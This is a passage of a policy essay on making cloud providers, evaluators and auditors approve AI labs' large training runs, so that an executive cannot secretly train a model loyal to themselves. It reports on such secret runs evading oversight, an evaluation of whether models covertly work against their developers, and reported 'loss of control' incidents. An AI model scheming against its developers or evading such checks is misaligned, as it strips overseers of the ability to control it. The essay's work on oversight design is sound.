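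These sums cover whole customer relationships, and one refused run is a tiny part of them. At $50 an hour for each eight-H100 machine, the group's secret run on 1,500 machines would bring in about $162 million over ninety days, less than 0.2% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue. Under a take-or-pay contract with an approval clause, the provider would lose nothing. The larger risk is that an annoyed lab places its next order elsewhere, which has become easier for OpenAI since Microsoft stopped being its exclusive cloud provider. A lab whose own board had asked for the check would have less reason to be annoyed.

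Part ownership gives a provider a reason to want the check. A secret model loyal to one executive could ruin Anthropic, and Amazon's stake was worth between $135 billion and $150 billion at the prices Anthropic was asking. But ownership also gives a provider a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. If news of a blocked run took $5 off the price, Amazon would lose $9.5 billion on paper, nearly 60 times the rent from the run. A provider would therefore find it easier to refuse a run if the contract let it tell only the approvers.

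Newer providers depend more on a single lab. Volta, the new cloud company with a $10 billion Anthropic contract, probably has no other customer of that size, so its managers would find it hard to hold up an Anthropic order because a signature was missing.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The agency had ordered all five companies to provide information. The staff found that the cloud companies got significant equity and rights to a share of the labs' revenue. Some also got rights to be consulted, a degree of control, or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services, and the cloud companies could get sensitive technical and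 business information unavailable to others.

The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a lab to change providers and could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The terms they described show that a provider can bargain for extensive rights over a lab's internal operations, so a right to ask for two signatures would not be unusual. They also show why a lab might hesitate to grant that right, since a lab that can't easily leave has little defense if the provider abuses it.

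Some of those terms have loosened since the study, particularly OpenAI's. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all still develop their own AI models and need the same chips as their customers. According to The Decoder, Microsoft said in early 2026 that it gave its scarce GPUs first to its own products, then to its internal research teams, and then to Azure customers.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that cloud providers might favor their own products, including in access to computing capacity. The providers' online marketplaces also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A lab that relies on its providers for both computing capacity and sales would hesitate to sue one over a refusal, even an unfair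 one.

Revenue from the lab and shares in it make a provider reluctant to refuse a run that the lab's leaders want, while competition with the lab gives the provider a motive to refuse or delay a legitimate run. Both conflicts of interest have less influence if the provider only checks signatures.

### What the law requires of providers

A legal duty could outweigh a provider's commercial interests, and US administrations have started to create one several times. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the duty, described earlier, to report large training runs.

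The department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required every provider to have a written customer identification program, recording details such as a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their programs to the department every year. The department could also have told providers to refuse or restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

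Public comment closed at the end of April 2024, and the department never issued a final rule. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the reports on AI training lost their basis. He left his own 2021 order in place at the time, so the department could in principle return to identity checks, but it had not done so by June 2026.

These checks on foreign customers would not have applied to an American lab's secret run. Heim and colleagues proposed extending record-keeping to domestic customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They also noted that providers already have legal duties concerning what customers do, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

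Export controls are the strictest rules providers face today. They limit which countries and companies may receive advanced chips. A law firm's 2026 guide for data center operators, republished on Mondaq, warns that a landlord who merely houses a tenant's GPUs can be liable, even outside the United States. It advises operators to know which GPUs are in their buildings, who owns them, who uses them, and for what purpose. A violation usually doesn't require intent. The civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases the government can bar a company from trading in controlled goods.

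The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added restrictions on the export and use of GPUs. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which it had not issued when the guide appeared.

A law that fined providers twice the rent for an unapproved run would make them less willing to host one. Microsoft would risk a $324 million fine to earn $162 million in rent from the secret run in the example, and its lawyers would probably insist on seeing the signatures.

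No US law requires a cloud provider to approve a domestic customer's training run. The European Union's AI Act, California's transparency law and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on the developer of the model. California came closest to imposing duties on providers with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask for the identity and business purpose of any customer renting enough machines to train a model it covered, and to be able to shut down all of that customer's machines promptly. It would not have required anyone's approval before a training run.

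### Past refusals

Without a legal duty, a refusal depends on whether the provider's contract allows it and whether the provider is willing. For example, in January 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, that it would suspend Parler's account the next day. AWS said it had reported to Parler 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge in Seattle declined to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler returned in February with another hosting company.

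The Parler case shows that a provider can cut off a customer in about a day and defend the decision in court. It is weaker evidence of how AWS would treat a lab, because Parler was a small customer and the posts in question were public, whereas outsiders cannot read the training data for a secret run.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defense ministry was using, but it continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had reviewed the military's use of its technology earlier that year and found no evidence that the technology had harmed people in Gaza, but it opened a second review after the report.

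Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and said it had not looked at the customer's data. A provider could check a suspected training run in much the same way, from its billing records. But Microsoft found the evidence only after journalists told it what to look for, and by then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings off Azure. A group that had finished training could likewise copy its model to another provider before anyone investigated.

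Sanctions have produced faster refusals. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within about a week. Microsoft had refused a substantial customer that had done nothing to it, because the legal risk of continuing looked greater than the cost of stopping.

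In July 2026 Nvidia began guaranteeing minimum revenue to smaller cloud companies that build data centers with its chips, in return for a share of their rental income above the minimum. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of these partners to lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, Nvidia preferred to spread the GPUs across several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most of them. Some partners objected that they should choose their own customers. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had put some deals on hold because of the dispute and internal worries about competition law.

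A Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company had paused the program, telling Tom's Hardware that it was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". That reply doesn't address whether Nvidia asked to approve customers, so the claim rests on the Journal's sources. If they are right, Nvidia could not easily impose an approval rule on its partners, even with $36 billion in commitments to them, and the rule served Nvidia's own commercial strategy. A lab's board that asked its provider for a signature check would face less resistance, because the provider would still choose its own customers.

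None of these cases involved a cloud provider refusing a training run by a leading AI lab. Such a refusal may have happened in private, since neither side would want to announce it, but a board has no public example to cite.

### Joint approval at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried joint approval for finished models through a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, set up to review the most capable models before either company released them. Its record suggests that this kind of approval can fail when the approvers depend on the companies to bring cases to them.

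In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud provider, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board approved the tests. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that a director who asked for the paperwork found approval for only one.

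If that account is right, an approval is of little use to directors who hear about it only from the executive who wanted it. In the training-run procedure described earlier, the provider contacts the board member directly and withholds the machines until it has the signatures. The Deployment Safety Board could not block a release this way, because Microsoft's engineers already had the model.

Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement of October 2025 also limits training compute, but the limits apply to Microsoft, the provider. Microsoft may pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's technology for this before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within compute thresholds. The companies said these were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but did not publish the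 numbers or explain how OpenAI would check that Microsoft complied.

Under the same agreement, OpenAI was to share its revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that it had achieved AGI, a decision worth billions of dollars. In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with a fixed date. According to Infobae, OpenAI must now keep paying until 2030, up to a cap, and may work with other cloud providers. The panel requirement had lasted about six months, and the two companies could drop it once both preferred something simpler. A lab's chief executive and its provider could likewise drop a signature check, unless the contract required the approvers' consent to change it.

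### Objections to a provider's veto

Nvidia's staff reportedly raised competition law as an objection. In the United States a company is usually free to choose its customers, but competitors who agree not to serve someone risk a lawsuit. An approval clause that a single lab requests from its provider doesn't look like such an agreement. The risk rises if several providers adopt common rules or pool their records, as they would have to do to catch a run split among them. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because these would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. But these are the companies whose partnerships the FTC's staff examined. A law requiring the checks would protect providers more firmly than their own promises of good conduct.

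Labs also worry about what a provider that competes with them would learn. A provider already knows how many chips a lab rents, but a declaration would add the run's purpose and planned dates, which together give a good estimate of when the next model will appear. The provider needs the machine type, chip-hours and dates to set the quota. Only the approvers need the purpose, so the lab could encrypt it so that only they can read it. The provider would forward the encrypted purpose with its own copy of the numbers, and the approvers would sign both. Google would then learn little about an Anthropic run that it couldn't work out from the bill, but its staff could no longer question an implausible purpose.

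The most serious objection to an approval clause is that a government could exert power through the office, forms and habit of waiting for permission that the clause creates. The clause gives the provider no new technical ability, since AWS could switch off a customer's machines in 2021 and can do so today. In the Nayara case, a decision by European governments affected an Indian company through an American provider within days.

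Governments may also act against a lab directly. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, the declaration would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Pentagon's formal notice was narrower, the cloud companies continued to serve Anthropic, and Anthropic challenged the measure in court. An official who wanted to stop a lab's next model would find it easier to pressure a provider that already had a procedure for withholding machines.

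A contract can reduce this danger but not remove it. It could state that a complete set of signatures obliges the provider to release the machines within three days, and that the lab may otherwise leave without paying the rest of its minimum. An official who wanted a delay would then have to make the provider break the contract, which creates a public dispute, instead of asking it to process a form slowly. Labs that rent from several providers are safer still, because each provider can delay only its own part of their work. But renting from several also makes a secret run easier, so a board has to decide whether it fears that more than abuse.

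### Evaluators and auditors inside the labs

Independent evaluators are also candidates for the outside signature. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

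Evaluators can examine things a provider can't, including code, training data and unfinished models, so they could at least look for a secretly loyal model. But the labs have not given them power to stop a run, and the terms so far leave the labs in control of much else.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have had a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, and neither would Amazon or Google. Anthropic acknowledges that the rules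 on access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for the work themselves.

The labs and evaluators also argued over publication. Two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said that in early October both labs wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and does not seek to approve the full text.

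OpenAI dismissed three employees that month, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a run that looks odd.

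On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord. It announced them in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

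| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behavior by the model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
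| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A board would want that check on the chief technology officer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may speak to. Assessors also cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

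OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and if OpenAI won't confirm something Apollo learned in conversation, Apollo may say so in its report. These are real concessions for a first attempt. But an executive running a secret project would leave it off the list of models and runs the company offers for inspection, and METR would be studying a different run while the secret group trained on its 12,000 chips.

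Anthropic's written promise is broader, but its arrangements are less settled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing the company to accept embedded evaluators, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. If he is right, an Anthropic director's signature would be a weaker check on a founder than on a chief technology officer who reports to one, and an outside approver would matter more.

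The table compares a provider with the two kinds of outsider that the labs promised in September. The answers for auditors are partly guesses, because the accord leaves the details to each company.

| | Cloud provider | Embedded evaluator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The lab, for machines | The lab or the evaluator's donors | Probably the lab |
| Who chooses the staff | The provider | The evaluator, often with the lab's approval | Probably the auditor |
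| Can it see code and training data? | Normally not | Some, within an agreed scope | Depends on its contract |
| Can it hold back machines? | Yes, if the contract allows | No | No |
| How long does it stay? | Usually years | Six weeks to four months at OpenAI | Undecided |

An auditor suits a narrower task, such as comparing a lab's own job records with its providers' bills every two weeks. It would not have to decide whether a model is safe, which evaluators find hard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that evaluation results often provide little information about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Mother Jones reports that METR and a Redwood researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material.

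A board could use more than one of the three. It could name an evaluator as one of the approvers on the provider's list, so that the provider would withhold the machines until someone who had questioned the research team signed for the run. The evaluator would need a contract that covered every large run, lasted at least as long as the provider's, and that the lab's executives could not end. OpenAI's longest agreement of this kind runs for four months, while Anthropic's contract with AWS runs until 2036.
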